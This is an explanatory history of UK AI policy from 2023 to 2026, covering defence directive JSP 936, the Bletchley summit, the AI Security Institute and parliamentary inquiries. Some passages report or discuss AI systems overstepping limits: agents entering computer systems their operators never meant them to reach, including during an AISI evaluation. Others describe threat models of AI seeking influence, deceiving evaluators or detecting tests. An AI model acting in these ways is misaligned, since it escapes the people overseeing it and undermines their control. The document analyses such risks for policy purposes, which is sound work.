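A House of Lords committee chaired by Lord Lisvane spent most of 2023 examining AI in weapon systems. In its report *Proceed with Caution*, published that December, the committee concluded that the government had not lived up to its aspiration to be ambitious, safe and responsible. It objected that Britain had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, and suggested one that distinguished between fully and partially autonomous systems. It also called for human control at every stage of a weapon's life, better procurement of software and data, and more opportunity for Parliament to scrutinise the subject.

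On nuclear weapons, the committee recognised that AI might improve early warning and help analysts compare intelligence from different sources. But AI could shorten the time for a decision, and an enemy might hack it or poison its training data. The committee asked the government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications, a request that goes well beyond the 2022 pledges.

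Ministers replied in February 2024 and left their policy largely unchanged. They declined to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, and stood by human political control of nuclear weapons instead of taking up the proposed ban. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* describes working with allies on norms for military AI, so that illegal, unsafe or unethical uses would be "identified, attributed and held to account". The 2022 strategy contains a very similar sentence.

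The ministry could give its own staff a working definition of autonomous weapons without offering one in treaty talks. There is a case for keeping definitions out of those talks, because other states could use Britain's wording against it. Within months the ministry had given staff a definition of autonomous systems in general, as systems that can choose a course of action towards a human's goal without depending on human oversight, but it had not given them one for weapons.

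### JSP 936: from principles to procedure

That description comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936. Staff already had an internal version that spring, according to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), and the public version is dated November. JSP 936 covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that recommend battle plans and language models used in personnel work, but not search engines, predictive text or low-risk uses of office assistants.

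A team that wants to use AI begins with an ethical risk assessment, which it repeats if the project changes materially. The team rates the risk by impact and likelihood, and the rating determines who must approve the project. "Critical" and "severe" risks go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. "Major" risks go to a central body such as the investment committee, and the service or organisation concerned can approve anything lower. Uses of AI that involve weapons, or are novel or contentious, get special attention.

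Teams base the rating on the risk that would remain with safeguards "in place and working as intended", so if a team overestimates the safeguards, a dangerous system could get a low rating and never reach a senior official. Rating the risk without safeguards would send nearly every weapon to the top of the department, which may be why officials chose the easier test.

The technical rules are stricter. Developers must keep a model's training data separate from its test data, and a different team verifies the result with a third set. Developers must also define the conditions in which the system will work, look for hazards that the AI introduces, and consider how failures might spread between connected systems. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that nobody may be able to explain a particular decision by a machine-learning system, and relies on testing to show how well the system performs overall.

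Each major organisation must appoint a responsible AI senior officer, and its board must send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The officer "must" be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it, but only "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that a country receiving British AI will use it in line with that policy.

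JSP 936 also requires staff to halt development or deployment safely if severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present. A system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must be withdrawn until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The rule is sensible for an unreliable drone, but it does little about a loss of control because it depends on operators still being able to switch the system off.

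The directive contains no list of forbidden systems, because officials believe that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. They admitted in the cover note that the directive was in many ways an "ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools were still in development. Part 2, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was "not currently available to the general public", according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from an online guide made with the ministry's research laboratory, so outsiders could not easily check how teams arrived at their ratings. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examined the requirements of Part 1 and the practical challenges of applying them.

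### The Commons inquiry and the changes since

The Lords had wanted more caution, but the Commons Defence Committee wanted faster progress. Its report *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, published in January 2025, found a gap between the ministry's rhetoric about AI and its progress. The committee thought the British defence AI sector had potential but was underdeveloped, and that the ministry too often treated AI as a novelty. It pointed to shortages of skilled people, weak digital infrastructure, poor access to data and a procurement system that small companies found hard to deal with. The ministry had identified nearly all of these problems in 2022. Both inquiries criticised procurement, so a better way of buying and testing software might have satisfied some members who wanted more caution and some who wanted more speed.

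The Strategic Defence Review set out the government's plans for faster adoption that June, including the Digital Targeting Web. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the work of the responsible AI officers, still treated the five ethical principles and JSP 936 as the basis of policy. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* noted that every major organisation in the ministry had by then appointed such an officer. Three years after publishing the principles, the ministry cautiously called this "the start of a journey".

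In June 2026 the government set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to get AI to the armed forces faster. The letter announcing it, the UK Government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), justified the urgency by citing Ukraine's experience and the speed of the technology, with the capabilities of AI models "now doubling every four months". JSP 936 is due for review at least every two years, and at the rate given in the letter, capabilities would double six times in two years.

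## The 2023 Refresh: a taskforce for foundation models

Rishi Sunak's government published its update of the Integrated Review on 13 March 2023, two years after the original. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was the main reason for the update, and AI takes up only a few paragraphs. In one of them, ministers announced a taskforce on foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. They first presented the taskforce as a way to build up British AI, but it turned towards safety later that year and eventually became AISI.

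### What had changed in two years

The UK Government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* kept the four trends identified in 2021, including rapid technological change, and concluded that all had accelerated. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, told MPs that the new approach was "an evolution not a revolution", according to the Government's text of the announcement. Ministers gave no figure for AI. Most of the new money was for the armed forces, which would get £5 billion over two years, with £3 billion for the nuclear programme and £2 billion for munitions.

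Officials thought digital technology and information warfare had helped Ukraine hold back a larger aggressor. They also saw states competing harder over technology. The United States and the European Union were investing large sums in their own chip industries, and more governments were restricting exports.

AI had changed too. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a rival, Bard, in February 2023. Ministers cited both as evidence of the "powerful potential" of foundation models. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, the day after the Refresh came out.

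Sunak had also just created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Refresh gave it the job of coordinating science and technology policy. Its secretary of state got a permanent seat on the National Security Council, so the minister responsible for AI would now take part in the council's discussions. But the department's "core function" was to put Britain at the forefront of technology, so the minister best placed to warn colleagues about AI was also expected to promote it.

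### What officials saw as the risks

The UK Government completed a rapid technology assessment of AI in January 2023, with help from the Office for AI, the Alan Turing Institute and several academics. Officials worried about whether people could trust AI in areas such as healthcare and driverless vehicles, and about the energy needed to train large models.

They also saw problems specific to foundation models. Developers can adapt such a model to a new job with far less data than they would need to start from scratch, so a large share of future AI products might be built on a few models. Any defect or bias in one of them would then pass into everything built on it. Because training was so expensive, a few organisations might end up controlling who could use the technology.

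These worries are about system failure and dependence on suppliers. The published summary contains nothing on hostile use or loss of control, although the full assessment may have covered more. Nothing in the summary suggests that the AI safety work promised in the National AI Strategy influenced it.

Officials ranked Britain fourth in the world for AI research papers but seventh for patents. For investment, it ranked between third and sixth, depending on the branch of AI.

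### The five priority technologies

The Refresh prioritises five technologies: AI, semiconductors, quantum technologies, future telecommunications and engineering biology. Including semiconductors partly made up for omitting chips from the 2021 case study on AI. Ministers kept the own-collaborate-access framework but again did not say which of its options applied to AI. For each technology, they promised assured access, a strong voice in how the world develops and uses it, management of supply risks and a plan to protect any British advantage. These promises all concern Britain's position relative to other countries, and a government could keep them even if nobody knew how to make the technology safe.

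Sunak wrote in the foreword that Britain was "a top five nation" in innovation, AI and cyber, without naming a measure. The January figures put Britain in the top five for research papers but not for patents. Even so, the claim was more modest than Johnson's. The Centre for European Reform noted in *The best national security that (no) money can buy?* that the government had dropped the promise to become a science and technology superpower by 2030, along with some of Johnson's "bombast". The government now aimed to "keep pace with strategic competitors", which the think tank still considered ambitious given Britain's low level of research and development.

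The government kept using the slogan in other statements, including the press release that announced the taskforce's budget six weeks later. RUSI's *Can the UK be a 'Science and Technology Superpower'?* calls the slogan "an uneasy mixture of policy goal and branding strategy", but describes British science as world-class by its share of citations.

The Centre for European Reform also complained that the Treasury had not allocated the money needed to meet the challenges in the Refresh. The complaint was mostly fair on technology. The taskforce had no budget yet, and although ministers valued the first projects under their new Science and Technology Framework at around £500 million, that figure mixed new money with old. They did plan to spend £20 billion a year on research and development of all kinds by 2024–25.

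### Whether the Refresh treats AI as a danger

The 2023 Refresh came closest to calling AI dangerous when it described what had changed since 2021. It said that technology had advanced and spread "in some areas – such as AI", leading to "an increased ability to threaten, harm and damage countries, societies and individuals". Its examples were commercial spyware, ransomware and offensive cyber tools. In each case the danger comes from a person or state using the technology for hostile ends.

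Two other passages are too vague to settle much. Ministers promised to get better at responding to "new national security risks" arising from global trends in science and technology. Those risks could include losing control of an AI system, but the phrase is broad enough to cover almost any risk. Ministers also expected foundation models to have "far-reaching implications for the UK's security and prosperity", but did not say whether these would be good or bad.

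The Refresh said that one of the taskforce's first priorities would be to present "a clear mission focused on advancing the UK's AI capability", and to identify action and investment "designed to benefit our society and economy". The two passages that describe the taskforce do not contain the words "safe" or "safety". Ministers used the phrase "existential threats" to refer to climate change and biodiversity loss.

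The Refresh presents AI as something hostile people might use and something Britain needed, but not as a danger in its own right. Ministers had some excuse for this, as they were dealing with a major war in Europe and ChatGPT was less than four months old. But officials could have repeated a statement from the National AI Strategy, which the Refresh lists among its supporting documents. In that strategy the same government, under Johnson, had already said it took the risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence seriously.

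AI is also missing from the chapter on resilience. Ministers chose five areas where they would reduce Britain's vulnerabilities: energy, climate and health; the economy; democracy and society; cyber security; and the border. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the 'Integrated Review Refresh 2023'* (2023) welcomed the emphasis on resilience but called for a single framework for managing extreme risks across government, based on "three lines of defence". Usually in that model, the people who run an activity manage its risks, a separate team checks their work, and independent auditors check both. Applied to AI, the model would have required someone outside the science department to assess the risks.

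### How the taskforce began

The idea of building national capability in foundation models had come partly from the AI Council, the government's group of outside experts. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, it sent ministers a memo urging them to act quickly. The following April, Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues (2023) expanded on this advice for the council in *The UK foundation models opportunity*. They argued that the cost of these models had left development to a few large companies, and that the longer Britain waited, the harder it would be to close the gap.

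They proposed seven functions for a national capability. It would test the capabilities and limits of models, and set standards for responsible research. It would also support British companies, encourage public services to adopt AI, provide shared infrastructure for open research, work with other countries, and secure access to the AI needed for national security. Testing came first on the list, but most of the other functions concerned growth and access.

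Lawrence and colleagues listed biased or false answers, threats to privacy, monopoly, job losses and the marginalisation of vulnerable groups as harms, and recognised that the models could contribute to malicious uses. They did not discuss loss of control, and wrote that foundation models "do not display the type of intelligence expected from humans". Ministers who relied on this advice had little reason to include catastrophic risks in the taskforce's instructions.

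### The £100 million

Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave the taskforce its first £100 million on 24 April. The UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt next-generation AI* describes the purpose of the funding as "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models". The taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. It would also help decide how to spend around £900 million that the Budget had set aside for a supercomputer and other computing power for AI research.

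Safety was much more prominent than it had been in March. Donelan said that the most valuable capability Britain could build was in "the safety and reliability of such systems", and that the taskforce would prioritise this. Ministers also wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety". Their main reason was commercial. Donelan argued that safe systems would give businesses and the public the trust to adopt AI, and the press release promised that adoption would bring faster diagnoses, less paperwork for teachers and higher growth. It cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity. This kind of safety covers a chatbot that gives patients wrong advice, but it offers less protection against a dangerous model that is also useful and popular, because people might adopt it anyway.

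Ministers modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, which had brought in outsiders to secure COVID-19 vaccines quickly, before anyone knew which would work. The new body would likewise have an expert chair and report directly to the prime minister, as well as to the technology secretary. Until ministers found a chair, they would take advice from Matt Clifford, who chaired the research funder ARIA.

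The comparison works for speed and access to the prime minister, but less well for safety. An independent medicines regulator decided whether each vaccine was safe, so the Vaccine Taskforce could concentrate on obtaining vaccines. No regulator had equivalent power over foundation models, so the new taskforce would have to both promote the technology and judge whether it was safe.

Ministers were also unclear about what they meant by "sovereign capability". The phrase usually means something Britain can use and control without another state's or company's permission, but people dispute the definition, and the April press release put "sovereign" in inverted commas. Ministers could have meant a model trained by the state, a British company able to compete with OpenAI, or enough expertise to buy foreign models sensibly. Lawrence and colleagues had envisaged a mixture of owning, collaborating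 and buying access.

The taskforce's £100 million budget, about $125 million at the time, could have paid for smaller models or a good deal of testing, but probably not for a frontier model. In *A New National Purpose*, Blair and Hague (2023) put the cost of training a model like OpenAI's at hundreds of millions of dollars and expected billion-dollar training runs soon.

### Pressure for more in June

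Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, published their report on 13 June. They called the taskforce's £100 million and the £900 million for computing a step in the right direction but too small. They estimated that the British state in 2026 would have only about as much computing power as OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4 in 2022, and would have to spread it across many uses. They wanted ten times the planned increase.

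Blair and Hague also criticised the government's advisers, who they said had missed the importance of large language models until ChatGPT was "headline news". The date of the AI Council's memo is consistent with this. They recommended dissolving the council and having the taskforce answer directly to the prime minister. The taskforce already did so, though it also answered to the technology secretary.

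Blair and Hague were more explicit than ministers about the worst possible outcomes. Their list of risks included AI systems smarter than humans that might pursue their objectives through "the seizure of ultimate control". They proposed a national laboratory, Sentinel, to research and test safe AI and to act as the "brain" of a British and an international regulator. Yet most of their report was about investment, talent and better public services. Like the government, they treated leadership in AI and leadership in AI safety as a single project, and they said little about whether the first might make the second harder.

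Five days later the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the taskforce's chair. The UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) records his agreement to sell personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them. This was a sensible precaution, since he would be advising ministers on an industry in which he had invested. Officials also promised regular checks as the taskforce's scope developed.

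### The July defence command paper

The Ministry of Defence published its response to the Refresh on 18 July. *Ministry of Defence publishes refreshed Defence Command Paper* (2023), by the technology trade body techUK, quotes the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, saying that new technologies were "not gimmicks" but fundamental to modern war.

The Ministry of Defence paper *Defence's response to a more contested and volatile world* (2023) treated large language models as confirmation of the 2022 Defence AI Strategy. It said that "a radical upheaval is underway" and that the ministry's response had to be "rapid, ambitious, and comprehensive". It promised more investment in military AI, a search for "quick win" improvements and ambitious targets for "AI Readiness" by 2025. The Defence AI Centre was now fully operational, and the Army had set up its own AI centre. The ministry expected generative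 AI, which produces text, images or code, to draft letters and write code to update "vital battlefield software".

The ministry planned to spend "significantly more than £6.6 billion" on advanced research and development; the 2021 figure was "at least" £6.6 billion. As in 2021, it did not say how much of this would go to AI, though it did give figures for smaller items, such as £30 million over four years for sensing technology.

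The most striking change was that the ministry now regarded "overall success in AI adoption as a strategic end in itself". Officials presumably meant to push a slow organisation into action, and the Commons Defence Committee later agreed that it was slow. But an army adopts a tool to fight or organise itself better, and a unit could meet a goal of adoption with software that helps with neither. The ministry also told its buyers to put speed first, "even if it forces us to increase our risk tolerance elsewhere".

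Officials acknowledged that sudden advances in generative AI had "heightened concerns about AI-related risks", but did not describe the risks. They promised frameworks to ensure responsible use, which led to JSP 936 the following year, and said they were ready to work with the new taskforce.

Critics doubted that the command paper would change much. RUSI's *Waiting for Godot?* says it doubles down on earlier commitments in the belief that technology, including AI, "will provide the answers". European Security & Defence, a trade magazine, called it "long on words but short on tangible detail", but thought the measures could make the forces more resilient and effective over time.

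## The Bletchley summit of 2023 and the warning about frontier AI

Less than eight months after the Refresh, Rishi Sunak said at the Royal Society that humanity might one day lose control of AI completely. The following week he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The Refresh had contained no such warning, and the 2021 National AI Strategy had contained only a few lines on the idea, near the end.

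### The warnings of spring 2023

Much of the pressure came from people who built or studied AI. On 22 March, nine days after the Refresh, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern machine learning, signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, another of those scientists, left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, also American, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Hinton signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whom Sunak had met the week before.

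The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, was also studying the subject and consulted more than 50 experts between April and September. Sunak announced the summit in June, and formal talks with other countries and AI companies began in early September, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). His representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, therefore had about two months to find wording that both the United States and China would accept.

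### Sunak's speech

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) began with the more likely dangers. He said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that terrorists and criminals could use it for attacks, fraud and disinformation. He put loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and linked it to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He quoted the extinction statement from May, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He still wanted to act because the consequences would be so serious and because AI developers themselves were warning about the risk.

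Sunak also said that the state should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework", because they were racing to build the best models and did not always understand what those models could do. Only governments, he said, could properly assess the risks to national security. The state would first learn to test the models, and Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", since he had a presumption in favour of innovation and nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

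Sunak cited the £100 million taskforce as proof of commitment, calling it "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". In April ministers had presented the same £100 million mainly as a way to build and adopt AI. The taskforce had since hired well-known AI researchers, so describing it as safety funding was probably fair by then. But the only new £100 million in the speech was for using AI to find treatments for diseases, not for addressing catastrophic risks.

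### What the discussion papers held

The UK government published three papers on the day of the speech. Its *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes them as the government's first official publication on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The main paper is *Frontier AI*. The Government Office for Science wrote a longer-term study, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), and officials drew on intelligence assessments for a shorter-term one, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. *Frontier AI* and Annex A carry notes that they are not government policy.

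| Paper | Period | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI* | No fixed date | AI will almost certainly keep making attacks easier for people with little skill | Possibly catastrophic, but "hypothetical and hotly disputed" |
| Annex A | To 2030 | Future dangers will include today's, on a larger scale | Too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, which many experts think highly unlikely |
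| Annex B | To 2025 | AI is more likely to amplify existing threats than to create new ones | Not discussed |

Officials were most confident about misuse. In Annex B they judged it "almost certain" (at least 95% probability) that generative AI would let less skilled attackers do things they previously could not, and "unlikely" (25–35%) that AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025. They expected the need for physical materials to remain an obstacle for terrorists planning sophisticated attacks.

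Officials were less sure about biological weapons. The models of 2023 could give instructions for laboratory work and help fix failed experiments, but *Frontier AI* said that nobody yet knew whether this helped an attacker more than a web search would, because studies had not compared the two. Experts also disagreed about how much AI would add to the danger.

Annex B's caution about hacking was reasonable over so short a period, but the situation soon changed. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that over the summer of 2026 AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had reached real computer systems their operators never meant them to enter. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days.

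*Frontier AI* describes loss of control in two parts. In the first, organisations hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper or works better than people, and competitors feel they must do the same. The economy comes to depend on systems that few people understand, and taking control back becomes expensive or dangerous. This can happen without anyone building a hostile machine. Officials compared the process to climate change, where many people can see a problem developing and still find it hard to stop.

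In the second, an AI system actively reduces human control. It would need both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome people trying to stop it. The disposition could come from a malicious person's instructions or from a flaw in training. Developers cannot write down everything they want from a model, so they train it to score well on measures of human preference, which only approximate what people want. A model might therefore learn a goal that nobody intended, and many goals are easier to achieve with more influence and less interference. Officials described preventing such goals as an unsolved research problem.

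The evidence on ability was much weaker. Models could lie consistently in simple deception games, and people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model tended to move towards its opinions. But no system could yet survive and copy itself across the internet without help, and the agents of 2023 often got stuck in loops. Officials also said that AI might speed up AI research, which would leave less time to prepare. Liam Byrne raised a later version of this concern, about AI improving AI, with the prime minister in 2026.

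In Annex A, the Government Office for Science added a third risk, that one company might pull so far ahead that its model ran, or underlay, many essential systems, which could then all fail together. The office also wrote five scenarios for 2030. In one, a company sells a system that it calls artificial general intelligence, and testers cannot tell whether the system is safe or has merely detected that it is being tested. In another, AI disappoints investors. None of the scenarios is a forecast, and the office deliberately made them all difficult by leaving out any new government action.

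The conclusion that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat is weak, since it would be true even if the probability were tiny. The papers don't estimate how likely losing control is, even in Annex B's set phrases for likelihood. The better reason for concern is that no one had a tested method for keeping control of much more capable systems, and several companies were openly trying to build them.

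In Annex A, officials also pointed out that many experts who claimed general intelligence was imminent had a commercial interest in saying so, because a reputation for powerful models attracts investors. This weakens Sunak's argument that the developers' own warnings deserved special weight, although it does not explain why academics such as Bengio gave the same warning. The reviewers of *Frontier AI* included Bengio, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who is more sceptical about extreme risks, and Alexander Babuta, who had advised the government in 2020 against letting worst-case scenarios guide policy.

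### The Bletchley Declaration

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners attended. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit aimed to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. In a press release, the UK government (2023) stressed that the United States, China and the European Union had all joined the agreement. Sunak had defended inviting China by arguing that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. Russia was not represented.

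The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) attributes the dangers of frontier AI to deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Its signatories were especially concerned about cyber security and biotechnology. They also accepted that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The mention of unintentional harm matters most, because governments readily agree that terrorists are dangerous, whereas here the two leading AI powers accepted in writing that a catastrophe could happen without anyone intending it.

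The commitments are much weaker than the warning. Signatories agreed to focus on building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing national policies, which they recognised might differ. They promised to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024. They said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities. They set no limit on what anyone could build, set no deadline for national policies and created no body to check on progress. They also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

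Sunak had proposed an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the government's post-summit report to Parliament listed a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio among the outcomes. The first full version, the International AI Safety Report, came out in January 2025, and British ministers were soon quoting it.

### The agreement on testing

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China had joined the declaration the day before, but neither its government nor any Chinese company is listed.

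The participants agreed that someone other than the developer should test frontier models, before and after release, for capabilities that could threaten national security, public safety or society. Governments would plan to invest in testing, "depending on their circumstances", and to work towards shared standards. They would also plan to share results, when safe, with countries where companies would release the model. Britain launched the AI Safety Institute, whose first milestone was to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024.

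This went further than the declaration because the companies took part, but it left two gaps that mattered later. The participants did not say what would happen if a model failed its tests. They also made each government responsible for ensuring that models developed in its own country were tested. Most frontier models came from American companies, so this responsibility fell mainly to the US government. Britain kept the right to protect its citizens from models released on its territory, but it would have access to those models before release only if the companies chose to give it.

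### Military AI

Neither agreement mentions military AI. The declaration's list of areas where AI was already in use includes housing and justice but not defence. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the first roundtable dealt with misuse and focused on biosecurity and cyber security. Officials stated in Annex B that they had not considered military risks.

There were practical reasons for leaving military AI out. States were already discussing it elsewhere, including at a summit in The Hague that February, and China and the United States would have been much less likely to sign a text that covered their armed forces. But the omission left the summit's account of the danger incomplete. *Frontier AI* said that loss of control could be catastrophic only if AI systems gained, or people gave them, control over something important, "such as military or financial systems".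 Three months earlier, the Ministry of Defence had called success in adopting AI "a strategic end in itself". Nobody at Bletchley had the task of asking how the ministry's plans might affect the danger.

### From taskforce to institute

The body that Sunak offered the world had quickly changed its name and purpose. Ministers announced it in the Refresh as a taskforce on foundation models, and by September 2023 they were calling it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, with Ian Hogarth still as chair. Sunak said it would test new types of AI and study every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers.

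Turning the temporary taskforce into an institute made it harder to close, and it survived the change of government in July 2024. Becoming an institute also largely resolved the taskforce's original conflict of roles, because the institute did not have to build a British model or promote AI to hospitals. However, it remained part of the science department, which was still responsible for promoting the technology.

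### Paris and the new name

The third summit in the series, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris in February 2025. Its declaration called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The Law Gazette counted 60 national governments among the signatories, including China's, but Britain and the United States refused to sign.

The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports the government's reasons. A spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the text but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* quotes a spokesman as saying "This isn't about the US" and reports his claim that the declaration did not reflect British policy on "opportunity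 and security". Britain did sign other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cyber security. Five months later, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the two objections almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

Some observers were not convinced by the official explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) argued that the decision damaged Britain's standing. The Law Gazette largely accepted the official reasons and concluded that Britain and the United States had refused to sign for apparently contrary reasons. Britain found the text too vague, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his Paris speech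 against an "overly precautionary" approach to regulation.

The objection about national security is plausible, since the Bletchley summit had covered catastrophic risks at length and the Paris summit focused on other subjects. The objection about governance is harder to believe, because the Bletchley Declaration, whose drafting Britain had led, offered no practical clarity on global governance either.

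Three days after the refusal, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", such as the risk of people using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's work did not cover bias or freedom of speech, and other programmes in the department would deal with bias.

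That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's announcement of the institute, in which bias was his first example of a risk it would study. Hogarth supported Kyle's version. Fortune (2025) reported, alongside the government's statement on the change, that he insisted the focus had been on security "from the start". Both accounts could be true if the staff had spent most of their time on weapons and hacking, regardless of what the prime minister had promised. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Kyle also said the work "won't change", and included Birtwistle among the worried experts. Fortune noted that Kyle's language about growth closely resembled Vance's speech that week.

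AISI gained a new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and was told to test models from any country, whether or not the public could download them. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that AISI was also working with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory to assess scientific capabilities with both civilian and military uses. This linked the government's work on frontier risk to defence, although it concerned what AI might help an enemy to make rather than how British forces used it.

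Loss of control remained in AISI's remit but became less prominent. Near the end of both texts, Kyle cited Bengio's report and said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the government must not ignore this. He announced no new team or money for work on loss of control. All his examples of the institute's main work involved criminals or hostile states, and the word "security" suits those threats better than it suits an accident with a system that nobody meant to be dangerous. AISI nevertheless continued its research on loss of control, including the Alignment Project.

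### What AISI can require in 2026

AISI still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Byrne, called AISI's work "invaluable" in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee early access to models, reports of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagreed about safety. The committee found ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reporting and any power to restrict or halt a release. De Zoete and Burnikell, the directors of AISI, which still describes itself as a research organisation, wrote to the prime minister that month in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

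The weakness of this arrangement became obvious that September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the White House asked frontier laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. The companies were still on good terms with Britain, so their goodwill was evidently not enough to secure access.

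MPs and outside writers disagree about the remedy. The committee wants powers in law, while Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that compelling access would require legislation but concentrate on making AISI useful in other ways. They suggest that it help British testing companies grow and that it lead research on verifying AI and tracing what agents do. A law would help more with a reluctant company than with a determined American government, because most of the leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction and could face contradictory orders from two states. Britain could threaten to keep a model off its own market, but much of the harm would fall on Britain.

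Testing also carries risks. One of the incidents Narayan described to Parliament happened during an AISI evaluation in which staff had deliberately given agents internet access. AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, and it is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. In the same statement, Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build the government's capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The money came through the Defence Investment Plan, so by 2026 a defence budget was paying for part of the response to frontier risk.

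### Risk policy or a bid for influence

Supporters of the summit can point to AISI, which came out of it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective" and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and with bringing technical experts into government for less than they could earn elsewhere. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that after the incidents of 2026, the decision to found AISI looks shrewder "with each passing day". The committee criticises the lack of legislation, but it also calls AISI an internationally recognised centre of expertise.

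Sunak's own speeches are the best evidence that he wanted influence and investment. In June, Sunak (2023) said in *PM London Tech Week speech* that Britain had to act quickly to remain one of the world's "tech capitals". In October he argued that leadership in safe AI would "attract even more of the new jobs and investment" that the technology would bring. Officials wrote in *Frontier AI* that the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust that would permanently deny people the benefits of AI. That choice is surprising in a paper that also discusses the permanent loss of human control, and it makes safety sound like a condition for selling AI.

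Cavanaugh and Camilleri count the economic results as a success too. They write that an "ecosystem" of think tanks and testing companies emerged around AISI and the summit, supporting 12,500 jobs and contributing more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The summit probably accounts for only part of this, since one of their examples, the company Faculty, was founded in 2014.

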